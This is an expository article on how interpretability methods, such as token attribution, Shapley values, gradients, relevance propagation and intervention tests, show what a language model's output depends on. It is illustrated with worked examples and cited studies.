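# Testing whether interpretability methods show what a language model's output depends on

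## What a claim about dependence says and how it can be tested

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. Interpretability research tries to explain why such a network produces the output it does. Much of this research concerns dependence, meaning what would have to change, in the text or inside the network, for the output to change. Three kinds of study address this question. Token attribution scores each piece of the input for its effect on the output. Interaction analysis looks for pieces that affect the output together. Studies of binding examine the network's internals to find out how it represents which attribute in a text belongs to which person or thing.

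### From a prompt to a probability

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network design that dates from 2017. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors up through a stack of layers. At each token position the layers share one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. An attention step adds information from other positions in the text. A small feed-forward network, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

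$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream that comes up from the layer below and $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after the attention step. The formula leaves out a rescaling step.

Because each component only adds to the stream, the stream at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything the components below have added. A researcher can delete or replace one contribution and let the rest of the computation run. In models that generate text from left to right, attention draws only on the current position and earlier ones. In "Ann loves pie", information about Ann can therefore reach the vector at "pie", but not the reverse.

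The prediction comes from the last position. The model multiplies the final vector there, $h$, with a stored vector $W_y$ for each token $y$ in its vocabulary, and the result $\ell_y = h^\top W_y$ is that token's logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}.$$

Researchers often work with the log-probability, $\log p(y)$. A tenfold drop in probability lowers it by 2.3, whether the token started at 90% or 0.9%. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, since the softmax denominator cancels. A single logit is a less reliable guide to probability because it can rise while its token becomes less probable, if other tokens' logits rise more.

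### Three claims about one prompt

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), a study of binding in nine language models, includes the prompt "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" Suppose a model gives most of its next-token probability to "Ann". A researcher might say the following three things about that.

The claim that the answer depends on the token "Ann" means that changing that token in a specified way, such as masking it (removing it or replacing it with a placeholder), would change the output. Token attribution addresses this claim.

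The answer depends on several tokens jointly. "Ann" supplies the name, but it does not settle who loves pie without the first "pie" and the question. If the answer depends on the tokens jointly, the effect of removing "Ann" and the first "pie" together will differ from the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Interaction analysis tests this kind of claim.

Inside the model, a pointer links "pie" to "Ann". Later layers use this internal value to find the answer in the text and copy it. Experiments that change only the prompt cannot show that such a value exists, so binding studies change internal values directly. They mainly use interchange interventions, which copy a value from the run on one prompt into the run on another.

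Each of these claims can be true without the next. A model might follow a crude rule of answering with the most recent name, which produces "Ann" here. Its answer depends on the token "Ann", and a good attribution method would give that token a high score. But the answer doesn't depend on "pie", either alone or jointly with "Ann", and the model uses no pointer. Only a different question ("Who loves jam?") would expose the rule. Evidence of joint dependence doesn't establish a pointer either. A model could work out that the question concerns the second clause and retrieve the name by its position in the list. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, most earlier work held that models do this.

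### Faithful or merely convincing

An explanation that highlights "Ann", "loves" and "pie" looks right to almost anyone, because a person would use those words to solve the puzzle, but it would be wrong for the model with the crude rule. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish between two terms from earlier work, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, while plausibility is how convincing people find it. Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

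They conclude from this that a test of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, a rule that many evaluations still break. If people could tell whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The test should also not use correct answers supplied by humans, because these reflect what the model ought to do, and a wrong answer needs explaining as much as a right one.

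If an explanation helps users make better decisions, that is little evidence that it shows what the model's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted tokens would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

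What should a test look at instead? When they surveyed existing tests, they found three assumptions underneath them, mostly unstated:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of each other.

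None of these assumptions is safe. On prompts that always ask about the last clause, the crude rule and a genuine binding mechanism give the same answers through different computations. The claim that tokens act jointly contradicts the assumption that contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the assumptions. They also doubt that perfect faithfulness is attainable, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will differ from it on some input. They wanted researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

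Later work has filled the gap with competing tests. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) holds that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This is easy to measure and close to what people want from explanations, but the result depends heavily on which related inputs are chosen. For example, the explanation "the model repeats the last name" would perfectly predict a binding model's answers if every question concerned the last clause. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so each test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and verdicts can differ between tasks and models.

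Some tests would pass an explanation whether or not it was true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a method in which one network describes an internal state in English and a second rebuilds the state from the description. The developers train the pair to make the rebuilt state match the original. But a description can contain enough information to identify a state and still misdescribe what the state does.

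Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which the model Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The proposed explanation was that the model first activates an internal feature for Texas and then arrives at "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the experiment could have shown it. Šekrst and Geld caution that the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model.

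### Faithful to which interventions

An intervention is a deliberate change to the input or to an internal value, made to see its effect on the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness in terms of interventions. Under this definition, an attribution is faithful only with respect to a particular model, a particular family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$, and it must meet two conditions.

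The first is agreement. The attribution's scores must predict the effects of the interventions in the family, to within the tolerance. Writing $\Delta\ell_y$ for the change in the logit of token $y$ that the experimenter observes, and $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ for the change that the scores imply, agreement requires

$$|\Delta\ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi.$$

Suppose an attribution method gives "Ann" a score of 3 and the first "pie" a score of 2, and masking each token alone lowers the logit of "Ann" by exactly those amounts. The scores then agree perfectly with the effects of single maskings. If both tokens are masked, the scores add up to a predicted drop of 5. If the observed drop is 3.2, because masking "pie" has little effect once "Ann" is masked, the error is 1.8, and the same scores fail at a tolerance of 0.5. Whether the scores are faithful can therefore be judged only for a specified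 set of interventions. If a researcher obtained the scores by masking one token at a time, they match single maskings by construction, so only other interventions can test them.

The other condition, validity, is that the model's training must have covered the altered states that the test puts it in. The training data of an ordinary left-to-right model contains few if any sentences with a placeholder where a name should be. When a placeholder replaces "Ann", the change in output therefore reflects both the loss of the name and the model's response to an unfamiliar input. When a test edits internal values, Madsen and colleagues ask that the edited values stay within the range seen in normal operation.

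The common failures of interpretability methods can be sorted by two conditions, agreement and validity. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read some property off a model's internal values, can succeed even when the model doesn't use that property, so its success doesn't guarantee agreement. Gradients measure the response to an infinitely small change, while people usually want to know what happens when a word is removed. Masking tends to fail the validity condition.

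The definition comes from the developers of Steerling-8B, a model that meets it by design because it is trained to fill in masked tokens, which makes a mask a familiar input. Read strictly, the validity condition rules out most masking experiments on other models. Researchers working with an ordinary model can partly meet the condition by replacing "Ann" with another name, such as "Sue", which keeps the sentence natural. But this is a different experiment, because a model that binds correctly will now answer "Sue", and the probability of "Ann" will fall sharply even though the retrieval works as before.

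The tolerance also makes faithfulness a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg had asked. To measure that degree, Barez and colleagues propose either the mean gap between scores and measured effects or the correlation between them. The correlation is less strict, because scores that are all double the measured effects still correlate perfectly with them.

The relative definition doesn't support a general verdict on the model's "true reasoning". Token scores could correctly predict the effect of every possible masking of the prompt without showing whether the model contains a pointer. That limitation seems acceptable in exchange for a property that someone can check.

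### Three levels of causal evidence

Much interpretability research involves no intervention. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of association, intervention and counterfactual to distinguish what different kinds of evidence can support. They illustrate the levels with a model that refuses some requests.

At the level of association, a researcher records a layer's internal values while the model refuses or complies, then trains a probe to tell the two apart. High accuracy supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that anything later in the network uses the information. Elazar and colleagues (2021, cited by Joshi and colleagues) found that how well a probe can read a property doesn't correlate with how much the property matters to the model's task.

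To test a claim about intervention, the researcher overwrites the values and compares the refusal rate with that of the untouched model. If the rate changes, the result supports the claim that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that this is the only refusal mechanism, because other parts of the network may also be able to produce refusals. It also doesn't show that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

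A counterfactual claim is about one run that has already happened. For example, after a user tricked the model into complying with a harmful request, the claim might be that the model would have refused if a particular internal value had been different. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) formally distinguishes a counterfactual from an ordinary intervention because in a counterfactual, one variable takes a new value while every random influence stays as it was in the actual case.

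In medicine, nobody can rerun the same illness without the drug. A transformer looks like an easier case, since with fixed weights and a fixed prompt the same computation can be run again with one value replaced. Joshi and colleagues nonetheless hold that most such experiments stay at the level of intervention and don't reach the counterfactual level, because the experimenter has no model of what should count as held fixed. That objection seems weak for a single raw activation. It seems stronger when the claim is about a variable such as "the person the question asks about", because then someone has to decide which parts of the internal state belong to that variable. They say it is still an open question when the two levels coincide in transformers.

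More data from a lower level usually will not answer questions at a higher one. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reports that Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the answers to interventional or counterfactual questions.

The pointer claim shows how easily a researcher can claim more than the evidence supports. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to decode "Ann" from the vector at "pie" and writes that the model binds Ann to pie. The probe shows only an association, but the researcher has described a mechanism. The researcher then overwrites the vector, sees the answer change, and writes about "the pointer". This evidence is better, but "the" implies that there is only one such route, and the experiment has not ruled out others (the problem of identifiability).

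Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how common this is. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the level of the method with the level that the wording implied. The wording was stronger than the evidence in 53.5% of the claims they could score, and in 47% under a stricter coding that disregarded phrases that may be just convention. These figures are uncertain because a language model did the main annotation, under human oversight, and when seven models repeated the annotation their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The coding also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The study measures how a hurried reader could take the sentences, and Joshi and colleagues warn against using it to call the underlying findings unreliable.

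Their classification is also inconsistent in places. They class token attribution as associational, yet they count changes to the prompt as interventions, and masking a token changes the prompt. They class interchange interventions as interventional evidence in their codebook but as counterfactual evidence in their closing checklist. It is safer to classify evidence by what the experimenter did to the model than by the name of the method.

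### What a dependence claim must specify

Barez and colleagues define the effect of an intervention on an input $x$ as

$$s(S,x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $M$ is the quantity measured on its output, $S$ is the part that the experimenter changes, and $\tilde{h}_S$ is what it changes to. Their formula concerns internal components, but it works as well for tokens. Add the set of inputs from which $x$ comes, and these are the four things that any claim about dependence has to state. For the three claims about Ann and the pie, a full statement might look like this:

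| Claim | Output quantity | Thing changed | Changed to | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on "Ann" | Log-probability of "Ann" | The token "Ann" | Another name from a fixed list | Two-clause prompts of this form, with varied names and foods |
| "Ann" and the first "pie" act jointly | Log-probability of "Ann" | Each token alone, then both | A placeholder | The same prompts |
| A pointer links "pie" to "Ann" | Logit of "Ann" minus logit of each rival name | The residual stream at the last position, at one layer | Its value from the run on a prompt with other pairings | Matched pairs of prompts |

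Changing any part of a claim about dependence, such as the output quantity, may change whether the claim is true. For example, replacing "Ann" with "Sue" has an enormous effect on the log-probability of "Ann" but may have no effect on whether the model names the person who loves pie.

Averages over inputs can be misleading too. An intervention that raises the measured quantity by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest has a mean effect of zero, so Barez and colleagues also measure the share of inputs on which the effect exceeds some minimum size.

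Authors probably leave the range of inputs vague more often than any other part of a claim about dependence, and whether the claim is true can depend on that range. Earlier studies had good evidence that models retrieve a bound name by its position when the prompt contains two or three clauses like "Ann loves pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues extended the list to twenty clauses with three entities each, and position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle of the list.

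## Scoring tokens by their effect on the output

Two analysts can correctly apply token attribution to the same model prediction and get very different scores. Each has to choose which output quantity to explain, what to replace a removed token with, and how to divide credit among tokens that jointly affect the output.

### Choosing the output quantity

Many methods explain the logit of the token that the model produced, but that logit can rise together with those of competing tokens. In the prompt about Ann and the pie, the word "Who" probably raises the logits of both "Ann" and "Pete", since both are names. Explaining the logit of "Ann" minus the logit of "Pete" removes that shared effect and leaves only what made the model prefer one to the other. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explained the logit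 of the verb form that the model predicted minus the logit of the form with the opposite number, such as "is" minus "are".

If the answer has several tokens, a natural target is the log-probability of the whole answer. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, build it from the model's next-token probabilities:

$$\log P(r\mid p)=\sum_j \log P(r_j\mid p,\, r_{<j}).$$

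Here $p$ is the prompt, $r$ is the answer and $r_{<j}$ is the part of the answer before token $j$. The answer stays fixed while the prompt changes, so the score measures how likely the same words remain. If changing the prompt makes the model prefer "It's Ann" to "Ann", the log-probability of "Ann" falls, although the answer means the same. The sum also doesn't show which words in the answer depend most on the prompt. In the answer "Ann loves pie", the prompt mostly determines "Ann", and the other two words are easy to predict once "Ann" is there.

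### Choosing what replaces a token

Each score compares the model's output on the full prompt with its output when part of the prompt is removed, and researchers remove that part in different ways. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) deletes the text, which shifts everything after it to earlier positions. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the token in place but stops the model from attending to it. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, with zeros. These interventions can give different scores because each makes the input unfamiliar differently.

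Shilpika and colleagues avoid odd inputs by averaging over every token that could have stood in the same place. Their score for token $i$ is

$$A_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_t P(t\mid p_{-i})\,P(r\mid p_{i\to t})},$$

where $t$ runs through the vocabulary, $p_{i\to t}$ is the prompt with $t$ at position $i$, and $P(t\mid p_{-i})$ is the probability of $t$ at that position given the rest of the prompt. Likely substitutes count most, so the text that the model sees is mostly natural. The price is that a token scores close to zero whenever the rest of the prompt makes it nearly certain, because the average then consists almost entirely of the original prompt. The second "loves" in the pie prompt might get almost no credit for this reason, even if deleting it would change the answer.

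### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The most direct rule for credit is to remove one token and record the change. Researchers call it occlusion or leave-one-out:

$$\text{LOO}_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $f(x)$ is the output quantity and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without token $i$. It takes one extra run of the model per token, which becomes expensive for long documents. *AttriBoT* (2024) cuts the cost by, among other things, running the removals on a smaller model, but the smaller that model is, the less its scores match those of the large one.

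Suppose a model scores film reviews for positive sentiment, and one review contains the phrase "never fails". An analyst masks the two words in every combination and gets these scores:

| Words left visible | Positive-sentiment score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "never" only | −1 |
| "fails" only | −2 |
| Both | 2 |

Removing "never" from the full phrase lowers the sentiment score from 2 to −2, so the word's leave-one-out score is 4. Removing "fails" lowers the sentiment score from 2 to −1, so its leave-one-out score is 3. These add up to 7, but the phrase raises the sentiment by only 2. Removing either word destroys the phrase, so each word's leave-one-out score includes the phrase's whole effect.

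Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, avoid this double counting. The analyst starts with everything masked, reveals the tokens one by one, and notes how much each changes the score as it appears. The Shapley value is a token's average change over all possible orders. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are visible, and $d$ the number of tokens. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey, give the formula as

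$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all tokens. The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ come before token $i$ in a random order. With two words there are only two orders:

| | "never" | "fails" |
|---|---|---|
| Change when "never" appears first | −1 | 3 |
| Change when "fails" appears first | 4 | −2 |
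| Shapley value (average of the two) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out score | 4 | 3 |

The Shapley values add up to 2, the difference between the full phrase and none of it. Both values are positive, even though each word on its own lowers the score. Someone who read the 0.5 as "the word 'fails' makes this model more positive" would be wrong about every review in which the word stands alone. The 0.5 is the average of the word's two effects, −2 and 3, and isn't close to either. Leave-one-out also misses the negative effect, since it only measures what a word does when the other is present. The two words interact, and one number per word can't represent that.

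Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with these four properties: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal scores, a player who never changes anything gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the scores. This is a strong argument for the rule once $v$ is given, but it doesn't help choose $v$. Sarpong and Commey distinguish a version of $v$ that fills the gaps from a reference regardless of the visible words from one that fills them with what usually accompanies those words. The two match only when the features are statistically independent, which words in a sentence are not.

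Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of tokens, which is over a million subsets for a 20-token prompt. KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, samples subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. If it used every subset, the fitted coefficients would equal the Shapley values.

### Gradients

Because a network is differentiable, one backward pass can score all the tokens at once. Gradient times input multiplies each token's embedding $x_i$ by the gradient of the output with respect to it:

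$$R_i=x_i\cdot\nabla_{x_i} f(x).$$

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the embedding changes. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding therefore estimates how much the output would change if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the rate stayed constant. The estimate is exact for a linear model. In a deep network, a decisive token can get a score near zero because the output has levelled off and small changes to the embedding no longer affect it.

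Integrated gradients replaces the rate at one point with the average rate along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the real one:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the formula, $x_i$ is a single coordinate of a token's embedding, and the token's score is the sum of its coordinates' scores. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. The scores always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, because adding up the rates of change along a path gives the total change.

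The "never fails" table shows how these methods relate to the earlier ones. Let $a$ and $b$ be the visibility of "never" and "fails", from 0 (masked) to 1 (fully visible), and suppose the sentiment score between the four known cases is $-a-2b+5ab$. At $a=b=1$, the gradients with respect to $a$ and $b$ are $-1+5=4$ and $-2+5=3$, so gradient times input gives the leave-one-out scores. Along the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the gradients average 1.5 and 0.5, so integrated gradients gives the Shapley values. In a real network, the output between the known cases is less regular, and the scores no longer match.

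If the baseline masks only "fails", integrated gradients gives "never" a score of 0 and "fails" a score of 3. The model and the review haven't changed, but the scores now divide the difference between the model's output for "never" alone and its output for the whole phrase. Readers therefore need to know the baseline to interpret a result from integrated gradients. For text, a common baseline is the zero vector, which doesn't correspond to any actual word.

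### Relevance propagation in transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each step among the values that produced it. In a linear layer, where each output is $z_j=\sum_k x_k w_{kj}$, the inputs share the relevance $R_j$ in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j.$$

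The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. In a purely linear network the result equals leave-one-out.

Attention is harder to handle because it multiplies two things that both depend on the input. For each position, an attention head computes a weight for every position it can read, then adds up those positions' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. CP-LRP, a rule from 2022, treats the weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the value vectors. AttnLRP, from 2024, sends half to each factor, and the half that goes to the weights continues back to the tokens that determined them. In the pie prompt, the "pie" in the question may affect the output mainly by directing attention to "Ann", and CP-LRP assigns no relevance for that effect.

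Arras and colleagues showed how to compute both variants as gradient times input, with certain quantities held constant or halved in the backward pass. Both therefore take about as much computation as a plain gradient.

The halving rule can give different scores to networks that compute the same function, as You and colleagues demonstrate with the product of 2, 3 and 4. If the network computes $(2\times3)\times4$, the three inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $2\times(3\times4)$, they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives 24 to each input in both cases. They also built two small attention networks that computed the same function in a different order, and the AttnLRP scores of the two correlated at only 0.79. These networks lacked the softmax step of real attention, and that step prevents the same reordering in an ordinary transformer.

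You et al. compared each method with leave-one-out on film reviews, using BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. On short reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, it was about 0.25 for both. Integrated gradients had a correlation of roughly zero on both sets, but that alone doesn't make it wrong, because it divides a different total among the tokens.

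For decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right, the evidence is mixed. Arras and colleagues measured how highly each method ranked a verb's grammatical subject, with a score of 1 if the subject always came first. AttnLRP scored higher than the older rule on Llama-3.2-1B (0.81 to 0.53) but lower on GPT-2 small (0.63 to 0.71), and the researchers could not explain the reversal. The test also assumes that the model relies on the grammatical subject, so it partly measures plausibility. There doesn't seem to be a good general reason to prefer either rule.

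Layer-wise target propagation, a newer method from Jantsch and colleagues, belongs to the same family. It takes the stored vector $W_y$ of the token being explained and carries it backwards through a linearised copy of the network. An input token's score is the dot product of its embedding and the vector that arrives at its position. The analyst has to set weights for the routes through attention, and so explicitly chooses the split between directing attention and supplying content.

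### Why attention weights are not enough

Attention weights show which positions a head reads from, but not how much each position adds to the stream, because the head multiplies each weight by a value vector whose length varies. A token with weight 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a token with weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore combine the weight with the value vector's length and with how closely its direction matches that of the layer's output. In several decoder-only models, this measure identified the important tokens better than attention weights did. It also helps with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention but supply little content. Earlier work treated sinks as a place for surplus attention to go, but Cunningham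 and Muça Cirone found that sinks actively suppress information.

Attention weights also have no sign, so they can't show that a word lowered the score. They are the same whichever output token the analyst wants to explain. In the upper layers, the vector at a position already contains information from other positions, so attention to that position isn't attention to the original token. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, is meant to correct for this mixing, but its scores correlated at only 0.08 and 0.04 with leave-one-out in the BERT experiments.

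Still, attention can be a decent guide to which tokens to examine. In a deletion test, Jantsch and colleagues ranked the tokens of factual prompts for Llama-3.1-8B and blanked the highest-ranked ones. A lower score means the correct answer lost more of its probability. The last layer's attention scored 5.3, their own method 5.8, integrated gradients 9.9 and a random ranking 14.2.

### Regression on random masks

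When the input is a long document, analysts often score whole sentences and estimate all the scores together. *ContextCite* (2024) does this with a surrogate, a simple function that imitates the model on masked versions of one input. The procedure draws random masks that keep or remove each sentence, runs the model on each masked document, and records the probability $P_m$ of the original response. It then fits a linear function to the results, in essence by minimising

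$$\sum_m\Big(\log\frac{P_m}{1-P_m}-b-\sum_i w_i z_{m,i}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|,$$

where $z_{m,i}$ is 1 if mask $m$ keeps sentence $i$ and 0 if it removes it. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The target is the log-odds because a probability can't leave the range from 0 to 1, while a linear function can. The last term, the LASSO penalty, pushes small weights to exactly zero. If a response depends on only a few sentences, this allows a good fit from fewer masks than there are sentences.

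An advantage of regression is that we can measure how badly it fits. With the four "never fails" cases and no penalty, the fitted weights are 1.5 and 0.5, the same as the Shapley values (with more than two tokens, the two methods generally differ). But the fitted function misses each of the four observed scores by 1.25. An analyst can tell from these errors that separate scores describe the phrase poorly, but can't tell this from the Shapley values alone.

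Regression can also make attention more useful. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a predictor on the measured effects of removals, with each head's attention weights as inputs. The predictor learns which heads' attention indicates influence, and it can then score a new text without many removals.

### Attributing the steps of a chain of thought

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. The text that needs explaining then includes much of the text that does the influencing. AttriCoT, the method of Wei and colleagues, splits the prompt and everything the model wrote into units such as sentences, and scores the influence of each unit on every later unit that the model wrote. For the written unit $y_t$ it fits

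$$\frac{1}{|y_t|}\log P(y_t\mid\text{earlier units})\approx\gamma_t+\sum_s\alpha_{s,t}\,I(x_s)+\sum_{\tau<t}\beta_{\tau,t}\,I(y_\tau).$$

The left side is the average log-probability per token of $y_t$. The $x_s$ are the units of the prompt, the $y_\tau$ are the earlier steps, and the indicator $I$ is 1 for a unit that is present and 0 for one the analyst has deleted. One run with a unit deleted gives the new log-probabilities of all later units, so the number of runs grows only linearly with the number of units.

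By default, AttriCoT deletes one unit at a time. This gives exactly as many distinct observations as unknowns, so without the optional LASSO penalty the regression fits perfectly and returns the leave-one-out scores. For "never fails" it would give scores of 4 and 3 with an intercept of −5. Wei and colleagues interpret the intercept as the log-probability with nothing before the unit, but in the table the score with both words masked is 0. A larger version of the method also deletes random pairs of units, which improved results only slightly. This is unsurprising because the equation has no term for the joint effect of two steps.

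Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five sets of problems, from school mathematics to logic puzzles. They deleted the units that each method ranked highest and measured how far the log-probability of the later text fell. AttriCoT nearly always did best among methods that needed similar amounts of computation. On the school problems, it scored 231 with one model, compared with 196 for the next-best method, Thought Anchors. With another model, the gap was only 167 to 161. Part of AttriCoT's lead probably comes from being fitted to log-probability, the same quantity the test measures, whereas Thought Anchors measures the shift in the model's whole distribution over next tokens.

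The scores also suggested that the question's influence, relative to that of earlier steps, was high at the start, fell, and rose again somewhere between the middle and four-fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues suspect that the models return to the question to check an answer, but they haven't tested this.

The scores describe one written chain, with all the other steps left in place. If step 3 works out a number and step 4 repeats it, deleting step 3 may barely affect step 7, even though the model might never have reached that number without step 3. A researcher has to let the model continue from the altered text many times to find out what it would have written instead, which takes far more computation.

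### What Shapley values and integrated gradients cannot reveal

People often read a positive score as a sign that more of a feature would raise the output, and a zero score as a sign that the feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that neither inference is safe for a large class of methods. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

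- **Completeness:** the scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Shapley values (in the common SHAP version) and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that some of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. Its other assumption is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

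Now suppose a user wants to decide between two possible behaviours near the input, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, and sees only the attribution scores. Let specificity be the user's chance of being right in the worst case among models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the same for the second. Then, however the user interprets the scores,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

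A coin toss achieves 0.5 and 0.5, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness forces the score to be $f(x)$ minus the output at the baseline. Suppose one model's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the input, while another's rises from 0 to 3 and is falling when it reaches 2 at the input. The feature gets a score of 2 in both models, but a small increase in it raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both.

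This result covers the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks, none of them language models, on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler local methods such as the plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method beat chance by much on images.

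The theorem concerns what users can infer from the scores of methods that satisfy both properties, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The theorem as stated doesn't cover tokens that are either visible or masked, because they have only two states, though Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to features with more than a few possible values. The same kind of ambiguity still arises with two states. A second model might give a score of 1.5 with only "never" visible, 0.5 with only "fails", and 2 with both. Its Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, the same as the first model's, so nobody could tell the two models apart from those values alone. Yet in the second model each word alone raises the score, and removing "never" from the phrase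 lowers it by 1.5 instead of 4.

The theorem does not rule out every approach. All the usual methods recover the behaviour of a linear model, and the plain gradient reliably answers questions about small enough changes to the input. An analyst can also always query the model directly. For ten features and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs detect a relevant sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Questions about tokens often take far fewer runs, because the analyst can name the change in advance. Testing whether replacing "Ann" with "Sue" changes the answer to one prompt takes a single extra run.

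## Checking token scores against the model

Token scores can look convincing and still be wrong about what the model's output depends on, so the standard checks run the model itself. A tester masks either the highest-scoring tokens or all the others, and records how the output changes.

### Removing the top tokens or keeping only them

Two common measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that highlight the evidence for their predictions. Let $x$ be the input, $r$ the highlighted tokens, and $m(\cdot)_j$ the probability of the class $j$ that the model predicts for the full input. Comprehensiveness is the drop in that probability when the tester removes the highlighted tokens:

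$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j.$$

Sufficiency is the drop when the tester keeps only those tokens:

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j.$$

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near zero. Some papers flip the sign of one of these scores, so comparing numbers across papers requires checking which direction each paper counts as better.

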